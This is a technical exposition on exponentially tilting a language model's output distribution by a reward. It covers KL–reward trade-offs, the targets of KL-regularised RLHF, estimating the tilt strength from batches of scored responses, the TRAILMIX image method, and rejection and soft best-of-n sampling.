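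The rate at which the divergence grows follows from the product rule. The derivative of βm is m + βm′, the derivative of log Z is m, and m′ is the reward variance V by the variance identity. The two m terms cancel and leave βV(β). Since the divergence is zero at β = 0,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)=\int_0^\beta t\,V(t)\,dt$$

The gain in expected reward is the integral of V(t). Increasing the tilt strength from t to t + dt therefore adds V(t) dt of expected reward and t V(t) dt nats of divergence, so at tilt strength β, divergence grows at a rate of β nats per unit of expected reward.

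| β | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Nats per unit of reward since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.356 | 0.660 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.587 | 1.061 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.846 | 1.689 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 1.944 | 2.024 | 3.42 |
| Limit | 2.000 | 2.303 | 4.99 |

The last column always falls between the tilt strengths of its own row and the row above.

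Plotting the table's expected rewards against its divergences gives a curve called the *reward–divergence frontier*. The curve starts at the base model, with zero divergence and a reward of 0.5, and is almost vertical there. Its slope is 1/β, so it flattens as the tilt strengthens, and it ends at a reward of 2 and a divergence of 2.303.

The steep start means the first gains in reward require little divergence. For a small tilt, the gain is about βV(0) and the divergence is about β²V(0)/2, so doubling a small β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

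As the tilt strength grows, the divergence approaches −log P, where P is the probability that the base model gives a best response. Here the limit is −log 0.1 = 2.303 nats. Making a model always succeed at something it does once in a million attempts requires a divergence of 13.8 nats.

Zhou and colleagues show that the divergence in the other order, KL(base‖tilted), is the integral of (β − t)V(t) and keeps growing roughly in proportion to β at strong tilts. In the example it rises from 0.268 at β = 1 to 3.75 at β = 4, because the base model gives response A 60% of the time and the tilted distribution almost never does. KL(tilted‖base) can therefore level off even when the tilted distribution has almost stopped producing responses that are common under the base model.

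Adding the two integrals gives β times the integral of V(t), which is β times the gain. The main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is that the gain equals the sum of the two divergences divided by β. At β = 1, the divergences are 0.297 and 0.268, and their unrounded sum is 0.564, which matches the gain from 0.500 to 1.064.

### Why no other distribution does better

Suppose we want a high expected reward and a small divergence from the base model, so we score each distribution q by its expected reward minus KL(q‖p)/β. The tilted distribution scores higher than every other distribution.

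To prove this, write out the divergence of q from the tilted distribution instead of from the base. Since p_β = p exp(βr)/Z,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\log Z(\beta)$$

Rearranging,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{\log Z(\beta)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when q = p_β. So the best possible score is (log Z)/β, and only the tilted distribution achieves it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this proof but uses β for the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the β here. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) extends the identity to distributions with infinite divergence from the base,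 whose score is minus infinity.

At β = 1, the tilted distribution in the example scores 0.768. The base model scores 0.5, its expected reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. Always answering C earns a reward of 2 but diverges from the base model by 2.303 nats, so it scores −0.303.

The same identity shows that a tilt reaches its expected reward at the least divergence. Suppose that q has the same expected reward as the tilt, m(β). Then βE_q[r] − log Z is exactly the tilt's own divergence, and

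$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

If another distribution q has the same expected reward as the tilted distribution, its KL divergence from the base model equals the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the base model plus q's KL divergence from the tilted distribution. If q has a higher expected reward, its divergence from the base model is greater than that sum.

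A hard filter that discards response A and keeps the others in their base proportions gives B 75% of the time and C 25%, with an expected reward of 1.25 and a divergence of 0.916. A tilt with β ≈ 1.31 has the same expected reward but a divergence of only 0.511. The tilt diverges less because it keeps A about 19% of the time, and it matches the filter's expected reward by giving C more often.

Developers sometimes fix a limit on divergence rather than a tilt strength. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that the solution is again a tilt, with the strength chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. If the limit exceeds −log P, no finite strength reaches it, and the distribution restricted to the best responses is already within it. When the limit applies to the average divergence over prompts, every prompt gets the same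 β. If an extra unit of reward required 3 nats of divergence at the margin on one prompt and only 1 on another, shifting some divergence from the first to the second would raise the total reward. A shared β makes the marginal divergence per unit of reward equal across prompts, even though the total divergence can differ greatly from prompt to prompt.

### The target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning

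Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model to maximise expected reward minus a penalty of λ times its divergence from the original model. This is the score above with λ = 1/β, so the ideal result of training is the tilted distribution. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that two popular methods share this objective. RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) generates responses and adjusts the network according to their rewards, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

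The penalty changes which distribution is optimal, as well as slowing training. Without it, the optimal distribution produces only the highest-reward responses, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to infinity. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, because a useful language model should produce varied text and express uncertainty. They cite losses of fluency and diversity from unpenalised training in tasks including translation, summarisation and code generation.

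A trained network only approximates the tilted distribution, and perhaps no setting of its parameters reproduces it exactly. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising the penalised reward is still the same as minimising KL(network‖tilted), because the identity above holds for any q, including the network's distribution. That divergence divided by β equals the gap between the network's penalised reward and that of the tilted distribution.

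The order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects which errors are penalised heavily. If the target gives two answers equally often and the network gives only one of them, KL(network‖target) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(target‖network) is infinite. Training with a KL penalty minimises the first, so the network can drop good responses with only a modest increase in the loss. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues also study a family of methods that minimises the second, which penalises such omissions heavily.

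Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the frontier from base-model responses on two tasks, safety and summarisation, and compared it with checkpoints trained with PPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt). The checkpoints from both methods fell well short of the frontier on both tasks. Best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier without any training.

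The frontier is estimated from a finite sample, which places it too low on average because the sample misses rare high-reward responses. This makes trained networks look closer to the frontier than they are, so the estimation error doesn't explain their shortfall. It may also make best-of-n look slightly better than it is.

Comparing training algorithms only with each other does not show how far they are from the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty and plotted final reward against divergence for PPO and a newer algorithm, KLQ, on a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset. The two algorithms' curves were very similar, and the differences looked mostly like noise. Both algorithms could be near the best achievable trade-off, or both could fall short of it by about the same amount.

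It is also not enough to show that a trained model is *some* tilt of its base, because any model with the same support as the base is an exact tilt at β = 1 by the reward log(q/p), the log of the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. DPO uses this correspondence to derive a reward from a trained model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* cautions that this implicit reward changes during training, so the correspondence does not mean that training has maximised a fixed verifier's reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues treat post-training as an exact tilt by the intended reward, which they call a simplifying assumption.

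### The most reward a given divergence can buy

Mroueh gives an upper bound on the gain that needs no knowledge of how a model was trained. It applies when the reward has light tails under the base model, meaning that scores far from the average are very rare. The precise condition, called *sub-Gaussian*, is that for some number σ² and every t,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(r-m(0))}\big]\le \frac{\sigma^2t^2}{2}$$

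where 𝔼₀ is the average under the base model. A normal distribution with variance σ² satisfies this with equality. Under this condition, every distribution q with a finite divergence from the base model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-m(0)\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The bound follows from the optimality identity. For any t > 0, KL(q‖p_t) ≥ 0 gives KL(q‖p) ≥ tE_q[r] − log Z(t). Under the sub-Gaussian condition, log Z(t) is at most tm(0) + σ²t²/2, so KL(q‖p) ≥ tG − σ²t²/2, where G = E_q[r] − m(0) is the gain in expected reward. For a positive gain, the right side is largest at t = G/σ², where it equals G²/(2σ²). Solving for G gives the bound.

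The bound holds for any distribution q, so no algorithm can beat it. Doubling the largest gain it allows requires quadrupling the divergence. For normally distributed rewards, tilting reaches the bound exactly at every strength β, with a gain of βσ² and a divergence of β²σ²/2.

If the rewards lie in an interval of width R, σ² = R²/4 is always valid, so the gain is at most R√(KL/2). With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows a gain of at most 0.22. The bound also gives the minimum divergence needed for a given gain. If a fine-tuned model's average reward has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, its divergence must be at least 0.5 nats. A lower measured figure points to an error, perhaps a per-token average mistaken for the divergence over the whole response.

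If a smaller σ² is also valid, it gives a tighter bound. In the example, setting σ² = R²/4 = 1 limits the gain at β = 1 to 0.77. The smallest valid σ² is about 0.558, which lowers the limit to 0.576, close to the true gain of 0.564.

σ² can be much larger than the base variance V(0), so V(0) is not a safe substitute for it. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1 and the base model succeeds 1% of the time. A model that always succeeds raises the expected reward by 0.99, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model. Using the base variance, 0.0099, as σ² would put the largest possible gain at 0.30, less than a third of the actual gain. The smallest valid σ² is 0.107, more than ten times the base variance.

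Heavier tails allow larger gains in reward. Mroueh shows that if the reward has *sub-gamma* tails, which can be somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian ones, the bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence. He considers bounded rewards unrealistic because a typical reward model's final layer can output any number. With finitely many possible responses, the scores are still bounded, but their range may be too wide for R²/4 to be very useful.

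Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout RLHF training, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite this finding as something their Bayesian account did not yet explain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their exact formula disproves this scaling as a general law. They are right that the square-root bound is only an upper limit, and that it relies on an assumption about tails which their formula does not need. But for tilts, the scaling is exact when rewards are normally distributed, and for small tilts of any reward with nonzero variance, the gain is close to √(2V(0)·KL). At β = 0.5 in the example, this approximation gives 0.247 and the true gain is 0.260.

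All of this concerns the reward used in the formulas. A small divergence does not guarantee that responses are good by any other standard.

### The least divergence a tilt can have

Cohen and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction for exact tilts with rewards between 0 and R. Putting their limit on how fast the variance can shrink, V(t) ≥ V(0)e^(−Rt), into the integral of tV(t) gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)\ge\frac{V(0)}{R^2}\Big(1-e^{-R\beta}(1+R\beta)\Big)$$

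In the example, this bound guarantees a divergence of at least 0.067 at β = 1 (the true value is 0.297) and at least 0.102 at β = 2 (the true value is 1.061). The bound levels off at V(0)/R² as β grows. Since V(0) is at most R²/4, the bound never exceeds a quarter of a nat.

The bound is therefore a poor predictor of the divergence from the base model, but it can show that a sampler is not working. Its right side requires only the base model's reward variance, which can be estimated from ordinary samples. If a method claims to sample at strength β and its divergence from the base model is clearly below the bound, its outputs do not come from the tilted distribution. A divergence above the bound does not show that the sampler is correct, because a sampler can depart from the base model in the wrong direction.

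For planning, an upper bound on the tilt's divergence is more useful. Integrating t times the variance's upper bound, R²/4, shows that the divergence is at most β²R²/8. With a verifier reward of 0 or 1, the divergence is at most 0.125 nats per prompt at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 2. A developer can calculate this bound before generating any responses. At strong tilts, −log P is a tighter bound, but using it requires estimating P, the probability that the base model gives a best response.

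## Choosing the tilt strength from a batch of scored responses

A developer can choose β before sampling from any tilted distribution. Expected reward, variance and divergence at any tilt strength are all reweighted averages over the base model's responses, so the developer can estimate them for every β from one batch of scored responses. These estimates can be badly wrong when the best responses are too rare to appear in the batch.

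### Reading every tilt strength off one batch

For one prompt, draw n responses independently from the base model, with the same temperature and truncation settings as the final system, and score them to get rewards r₁, ..., rₙ. For any β, response i then gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta r_j}}$$

and the weights give four estimates:

$$\hat m=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad \hat V=\sum_i w_i(r_i-\hat m)^2,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i),\qquad \mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

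The first two are the expected reward and the reward's variance. The third is the divergence of the weights from equal weights, which estimates the divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model. The last is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted batch is equivalent to. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates on a single response.

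Generating and scoring the responses takes most of the compute, but it is done only once, because trying another β only requires recomputing the weights. Code should subtract the largest reward from every reward before exponentiating, which prevents overflow and leaves the normalized weights unchanged. The weights could also be used to choose a stored response to return to a user, but here they are used only to estimate averages.

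Suppose a batch of ten responses matches the base probabilities in the running example exactly, with six copies of A (reward 0), three of B (reward 1) and one of C (reward 2). The estimates of expected reward and divergence then equal the true values. The standard error below is the usual approximation, the square root of Σwᵢ²(rᵢ − m̂)².

| β | Estimated expected reward | Standard error | Estimated KL (nats) | Effective sample size |
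|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.21 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.34 | 0.297 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.587 | 0.29 | 1.061 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.944 | 0.06 | 2.024 | 1.1 |

The standard error at β = 4 is misleadingly small. The weighted rewards barely vary because nearly all the weight is on the single copy of C, but 35% of ten-response batches contain no C, and the estimate from such a batch can be at most 1. The effective sample size of 1.1 is a better indication of how unreliable the last row is.

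Divergence and effective sample size are linked. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of the weighted average of nwᵢ is at least the weighted average of log(nwᵢ), which gives

$$\mathrm{ESS}\le n\,e^{-\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

When the estimated divergence is 2.3 nats, the batch's effective sample size is at most a tenth of the number of responses. The estimate cannot exceed log n, which is 4.6 nats for 100 responses, however far the true tilted distribution is from the base model.

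### Solving for a target

The batch defines a distribution that gives each of the n stored responses a probability of 1/n, so the variance identity applies to it. As β rises, the estimated expected reward grows at rate V̂ and the estimated divergence grows at rate βV̂. Neither estimate decreases, so a developer can choose a target for either one and find the matching β by *bisection*, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer.

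Suppose the target in the ten-response batch is an expected reward of 1.25. The estimated reward is too low at β = 0 and too high at β = 2. The midpoint, β = 1, gives 1.064, so the right β is between 1 and 2. The next midpoint, 1.5, gives 1.356, so the right β is between 1 and 1.5. Further halvings converge to about 1.31, and twenty halvings in total locate β to within two millionths.

The target has to lie between the average reward in the batch and the highest one. If the average already meets the target, β = 0 is enough. If no response scores above the target, no finite β reaches it unless all the rewards equal it, so the solver needs a fallback.

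Pass/fail rewards need no search. Tilting adds β to the log-odds of success, so moving a success rate from q to q* takes

$$\beta=\log\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% takes β = 2 log 4, or about 2.77. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.83 nats, and 100 responses sampled from that model and reweighted at this strength have an effective sample size of about 31.

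The formula is exact, but q is an estimate. If 10 of 50 responses pass, the estimated pass rate is 20%, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. True rates of 9% and 31% are each about two standard errors from that estimate, and a tilt of 2.77 would raise them to 61% and 88%, respectively.

A limit on divergence is often easier to set than a target reward, because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale. If someone multiplies every reward by 100, the solver returns a β 100 times smaller and the tilted distribution stays the same.

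*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a language model on a single scientific problem in the hope of finding one record-breaking solution. Each step generates eight groups of 64 attempts, with every attempt in a group starting from the same earlier solution, and training weights each attempt by exp(βr). The rewards include inverse running times and programming-contest scores, which differ enormously in size, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose a constant β that worked across tasks. A large β destabilised training early on, and a small one left almost no training signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. So they set β separately for each starting solution by constraining divergence.

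*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on TTT-Discover, states the rule explicitly. The rule chooses the β at which the weights' divergence from equal weights is log 2, about 0.69 nats. Sharing all the weight equally among half the group would give the same divergence. By the inequality above, the effective sample size is then at most 32 out of 64. The solver searches for this β by halving the interval from 0 to 10⁶ sixty times. In the running example, the same divergence gives β ≈ 1.54.

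The divergence cannot reach the log 2 target when half or more of a group's responses tie for the highest reward, because with k of n responses tied it stays below log(n/k) at every finite β. Such ties should be unusual with finely graded rewards, but with a verifier they occur on every prompt that the model solves at least half the time. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses the same target and sets β to the upper end of its search interval in these cases. That is tolerable for weighting a fixed group in training, but it's a poor way to choose a strength for sampling, because an enormous β removes every response except the best.

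### One tilt strength for all prompts, or one for each

A developer can solve for a single β by averaging the estimated expected rewards over many prompts, with the weights normalised separately for each prompt. The alternative is to give each prompt its own β. A single β yields the most reward for a given average divergence, as the previous section showed, and the difference can be substantial.

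For example, the base model might solve one prompt 5% of the time and another 60% of the time. The two prompts are equally common and have pass/fail rewards, and the target is an average success rate of 80%.

| | β, hard prompt | β, easy prompt | Success, hard prompt | Success, easy prompt | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β per prompt | 4.33 | 0.98 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Shared β | 3.44 | 3.44 | 62% | 98% | 0.82 |

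The shared β reaches the same average reward with 18% less divergence because it forgoes the last gains on the hard prompt, which require the most divergence per unit of reward. Someone who needs a minimum standard on every prompt may still prefer the first row. A fixed divergence budget for each prompt, as in TTT-Discover, generally yields less total reward than a shared β with the same average divergence.

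A shared β can also be estimated more reliably. With 100 prompts and 50 responses each, a shared β is computed from all 5,000 responses, whereas a separate β for each prompt is computed from only 50. A shared β can be fixed in advance and applied to new prompts, but separate values require a fresh batch of responses for every prompt a user sends, which multiplies the compute needed to answer. The main drawback of sharing is that it assumes the reward's scale means the same thing on every prompt. That assumption is usually reasonable for a verifier. A learned reward model, however, may spread its scores widely on one kind of prompt and narrowly on another for no good reason, and a shared β then tilts the first kind much harder.

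### Solving during generation: TRAILMIX

Gourabathina and colleagues solve for β separately for each prompt, while the images are still being generated. Their image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of 100 steps. The method, TRAILMIX, runs four such processes in parallel and pauses them after steps 10 and 80. At each pause, it makes a preview of every image in eight coarse steps and scores the previews with ImageReward, a learned reward model. Bisection then finds the smallest β at which the weighted average of the four scores reaches 1. TRAILMIX draws four images at random with those weights, copying some and dropping others, and continues from those. At the second pause, the weights divide out the tilt from the first so that the earlier selection isn't counted twice.

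When no preview scores above 1, TRAILMIX treats the scores as normally distributed. Tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by β times its variance, so the fallback sets β to the mean score's shortfall from the target divided by the variance of the four scores. This keeps β finite, but for a given shortfall, selection becomes more extreme as the scores get closer together. If the scores average 0.5 below the target with a standard deviation of 0.01, β is 5,000, and a preview that scores 0.01 higher than another gets e⁵⁰ times the weight.

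The main results compare TRAILMIX with best-of-8. Both methods return their highest-reward image. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from evaluators separate from ImageReward. RareBench tests unusual objects and combinations, GenEval tests skills such as counting and position, and T2I-CompBench++ tests whether attributes, positions and numbers match the prompt.

| Benchmark | Stable Diffusion 1.4, best-of-8 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, TRAILMIX | Stable Diffusion XL, best-of-8 | Stable Diffusion XL, TRAILMIX |
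|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench, one object | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| RareBench, several objects | 52.3 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| GenEval, overall | 56.3 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| T2I-CompBench++, attributes | 59.2 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions | 20.0 | 19.2 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| T2I-CompBench++, numbers | 55.1 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

TRAILMIX matches or beats best-of-8 in ten of the twelve comparisons, though most of the differences are small except on prompts with several unusual objects. It uses 928 evaluations of the image network per prompt, compared with 1,600 for best-of-8, but makes 12 calls to the reward model instead of 8.

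The advantage depends on the reward model. When Gourabathina and colleagues replaced ImageReward with two other judges, best-of-8 beat TRAILMIX on GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ in every case, though TRAILMIX still always beat best-of-4.

With everything else held fixed on the older model, solving for β only matched the best fixed strength on two benchmarks, scoring 56.3 on GenEval (as did β = 20) and 61.4 on RareBench (as did β = 1). It was clearly ahead only on T2I-CompBench++, at 50.7 against 47.3. The main benefit seems to be avoiding a search for a good β on each benchmark. Solving for β also kept more variety than the strong fixed settings. On average, 1.95 of the four starting images had surviving descendants, compared with 1.06 at β = 20. Raising the target from 1 to 1.5 lowered all three benchmark scores, so the highest target a solver can reach is not necessarily a good one. With labels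 for the quality people actually want, the same weights could estimate where that quality peaks.

These image results are only weak evidence about text. Eight coarse steps give a rough version of a whole image, but a language model has to write out the rest of a response before an outcome reward can score it, so previews would need far more computation. Four scores are also a very small batch, and picking the best image at the end makes it hard to separate the effect of β from that of ordinary best-of-n selection. I expect the solving step to carry over to language models, since it is only arithmetic on scores, but the benchmark gains may not.

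### What 48 responses per prompt can show

Using the small-tilt formula βV(0) can make the chosen β too small. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, the formula predicts a gain of 0.298 at a β of about 2.2, but when Zhou and colleagues reweighted the stored responses, that gain took β = 4. Reweighting avoids this error and requires no new responses.

Zhou and colleagues report the divergence from base to tilted, whereas a divergence budget uses the divergence from tilted to base. The two add up to β times the gain in expected reward, so subtracting the reported divergence from that product gives the other. The table gives both divergences at β = 4, averaged over the prompts whose rewards varied. The last column averages the largest possible gain over all 128 prompts.

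| Model and task | Gain | KL(base‖tilted) | KL(tilted‖base) | Largest possible gain, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.403 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 0.298 | 0.746 | 0.447 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-8B, APPS | 0.342 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 0.348 | 0.882 | 0.510 | 0.320 |

With a budget of 0.5 nats for KL(tilted‖base), β = 4 is within budget for Qwen3-8B on MATH, but a developer who read the wrong column would reject it. Numerical integration and direct calculation agree almost exactly on the divergences, as they do on the gains, but neither comparison tests a sampler.

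Fitting one number to a batch also carries much less risk of overfitting than fitting a whole network to it. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt to compute a training update towards the tilt at β = 1, then measured how well the update's changes in log-probability aligned with the tilt's reweighting. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, three base models scored between 0.59 and 0.71 on those 16 responses, but only about 0.07 on 48 other responses to the same prompts. Alignment on the other responses was still well above chance, but most of the apparent progress was specific to the original 16.

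### Prompts whose rewards do not vary

Reward varied among responses on only 22 of the 128 GSM8K prompts. On the other 106, all 48 responses earned the same score, so every β gives equal weights, zero divergence and an effective sample size of 48. Tilting cannot raise the reward on those prompts, so the largest possible gain over all 128 is only 0.050.

If every response in a batch gets the same reward, they may all have passed, in which case there is nothing to gain, or all have failed. If they all failed, the batch may have missed rare successes, and more samples, a better base model or a reward with partial credit might help.

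A solver should first check whether all the rewards in the batch are identical. If they are, the estimate doesn't change with β, so bisection runs to the top of its interval and returns a β of, say, 10⁶, even though the batch contains no information about the prompt. Using the shared β is safer in that case.

Low reward variance also slows training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's parameters to raise the average reward of its own responses. They proved that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the initial reward variance, averaged over training prompts, to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. Training slows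 because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly.

Razin and colleagues ran experiments on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models of varying accuracy and built a sixth that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores. With all rewards on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and training on it raised the stand-in's score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Across the reward models, initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the increase in the stand-in's score. These results agree with the theorem, though a handful of reward models is a small sample for a correlation.

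An exact tilt is less vulnerable because, if a reward model shrinks the gaps between its scores by a constant factor, a proportionally larger β restores the same distribution. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so shrinking the gaps doesn't affect it.

Variance also depends on the base model. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another, and in the MATH results above, rewards varied on almost twice as many prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as for Qwen3-8B. A developer who changes the base model therefore needs a new batch, even if the prompts and the reward stay the same.

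### Good responses that the batch misses

A response with probability 0.001 is absent from 100 independent draws 90% of the time. A strong tilt can make such a response common, but you can't tell that from a batch without it.

Suppose a base model passes a verifier once in a thousand attempts. At β = 8, the true tilted success rate is 75%, but no batch of 100 responses gives an estimate near that. About nine in ten batches contain no success, so their estimate is zero. Most of the rest contain exactly one, which gives an estimated base success rate of 1% and an estimated tilted rate of 97%.

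Effective sample size detects only one of these errors. It is 1.07 when the batch contains one success, which is a clear warning. When the batch contains none, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, the best possible value. A high value means that no response in the batch dominates, but a response missing from the batch could still dominate the tilted distribution.

Missing responses also make a solver overshoot. Suppose ten draws from the running example give seven copies of A, three of B and none of C, and the target is an expected reward of 0.9. The solver returns β ≈ 3.04, but with C included, β ≈ 0.73 would have been enough. An exact sampler at the larger strength would reach an expected reward of 1.85, with a divergence from the base model of 1.71 nats instead of 0.15. If the reward is a reliable measure, the extra reward is a benefit. If it is only a proxy,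 the rare response may exploit a flaw in the reward model, and the chosen strength would make it the most common response.

The most direct way to avoid missing rare responses is to draw a larger batch. Being 95% sure of seeing a response with probability p takes about 3/p draws, or 3,000 when p is 0.001. A precaution that requires fewer draws is to cap β at the point where the effective sample size falls below a chosen minimum, or at the largest strength the developer would accept if the batch had missed something, whichever is lower. Testing the chosen β on a second batch catches estimates that depended on a few lucky draws, but it does little to protect against rare responses, because two batches of 100 both miss a one-in-a-thousand response 82% of the time.

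## Drawing samples by generating and reweighting whole responses

The simplest way to sample from a tilted distribution is to generate complete responses from the base model, score them, and choose which one to return. Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution, while soft best-of-n and Markov chain methods approach it as they use more computation. Best-of-n does not approach a fixed distribution, because increasing n keeps moving it toward the highest reward. None of these methods requires training, but they need a lot of computation when the tilted distribution is far from the base model.

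### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling generates a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(β(r(y) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest reward of any response the base model can generate. It repeats this until it accepts a response, then outputs that response.

The probability that a single draw is y and passes the test is p(y) exp(β(r(y) − r_max)). Summing over all responses gives the acceptance rate:

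$$a=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta(r(y)-r_{\max})}=Z(\beta)\,e^{-\beta r_{\max}}$$

Dividing the probability for y by a gives p(y) exp(βr(y))/Z, the tilted probability, so the sampler is exact even though it never computes Z.

In the running example at β = 1, rejection sampling accepts A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368 and C always. The overall acceptance rate is 2.154/7.389 = 0.292, so each accepted response takes 3.4 draws on average. At β = 2, the rate is 0.152, or 6.6 draws per accepted response. As β grows, the rate falls towards 0.1, the base probability of C.

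The number of draws needed varies between requests, and no fixed limit is enough for all of them. At β = 2, a system that stops after 20 draws accepts nothing on 3.7% of requests. Returning the last draw on those requests would make the sampler slightly inexact.

The maximum reward is known for a verifier that scores 0 or 1, but usually not for a learned reward model. If a developer uses a value M above r_max, the sampler is still exact, but its acceptance rate is multiplied by exp(−β(M − r_max)). At β = 5, overestimating the maximum by 1 multiplies the expected number of draws by about 148.

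If M is too low, the acceptance formula gives some responses a probability above 1, and the sampler simply always accepts them. Its output then follows a tilt by the capped reward min(r, M). With M = 1 in the example, B and C have the same acceptance probability, and the expected reward at β = 1 is 0.806 instead of 1.064. If M is fixed in advance, the target distribution is still well defined, and the expected uncapped reward never falls as β rises, because r and min(r, M) have a non-negative covariance. Raising M whenever a response's reward exceeds it is worse, because the outputs accepted before the change then come from a different distribution than those accepted after it.

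### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n uses a fixed number of draws. It generates n responses and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr). Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced the method and derived the probability that it returns y:

$$p_{n,\beta}(y)=p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{n}{e^{\beta r(y)}+\sum_{i=2}^{n}e^{\beta r_i}}\right]$$

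Here r₂, ..., rₙ are the rewards of the other draws. The expectation replaces 1/Z in the exact tilt and approaches it as n grows. At finite n and positive β, the expectation is smaller for responses with higher rewards, because the denominator includes y's own weight. Soft best-of-n therefore gives the best responses too little probability, and its expected reward never exceeds the exact tilt's at the same β.

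Their main theorem limits the error:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p_{n,\beta})\le\log\!\Big(1+\frac{C}{n}\Big),\qquad C=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(e^{\beta r})}{Z(\beta)^2}=\frac{Z(2\beta)}{Z(\beta)^2}-1$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. First, the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the expectation above is at least n/(exp(βr(y)) + (n − 1)Z). The logarithm of p_β(y)/p_{n,β}(y) is therefore at most log(1 + (exp(βr(y))/Z − 1)/n). Averaging this over the tilted distribution and applying Jensen's inequality again to move the average inside the logarithm gives the bound.

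The theorem requires independent draws and a finite C. C is finite if there are finitely many responses and their rewards are finite. In the example at β = 1, C is 0.783, so ten draws keep the divergence below 0.076 nats. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from n to about n/(1 + C).

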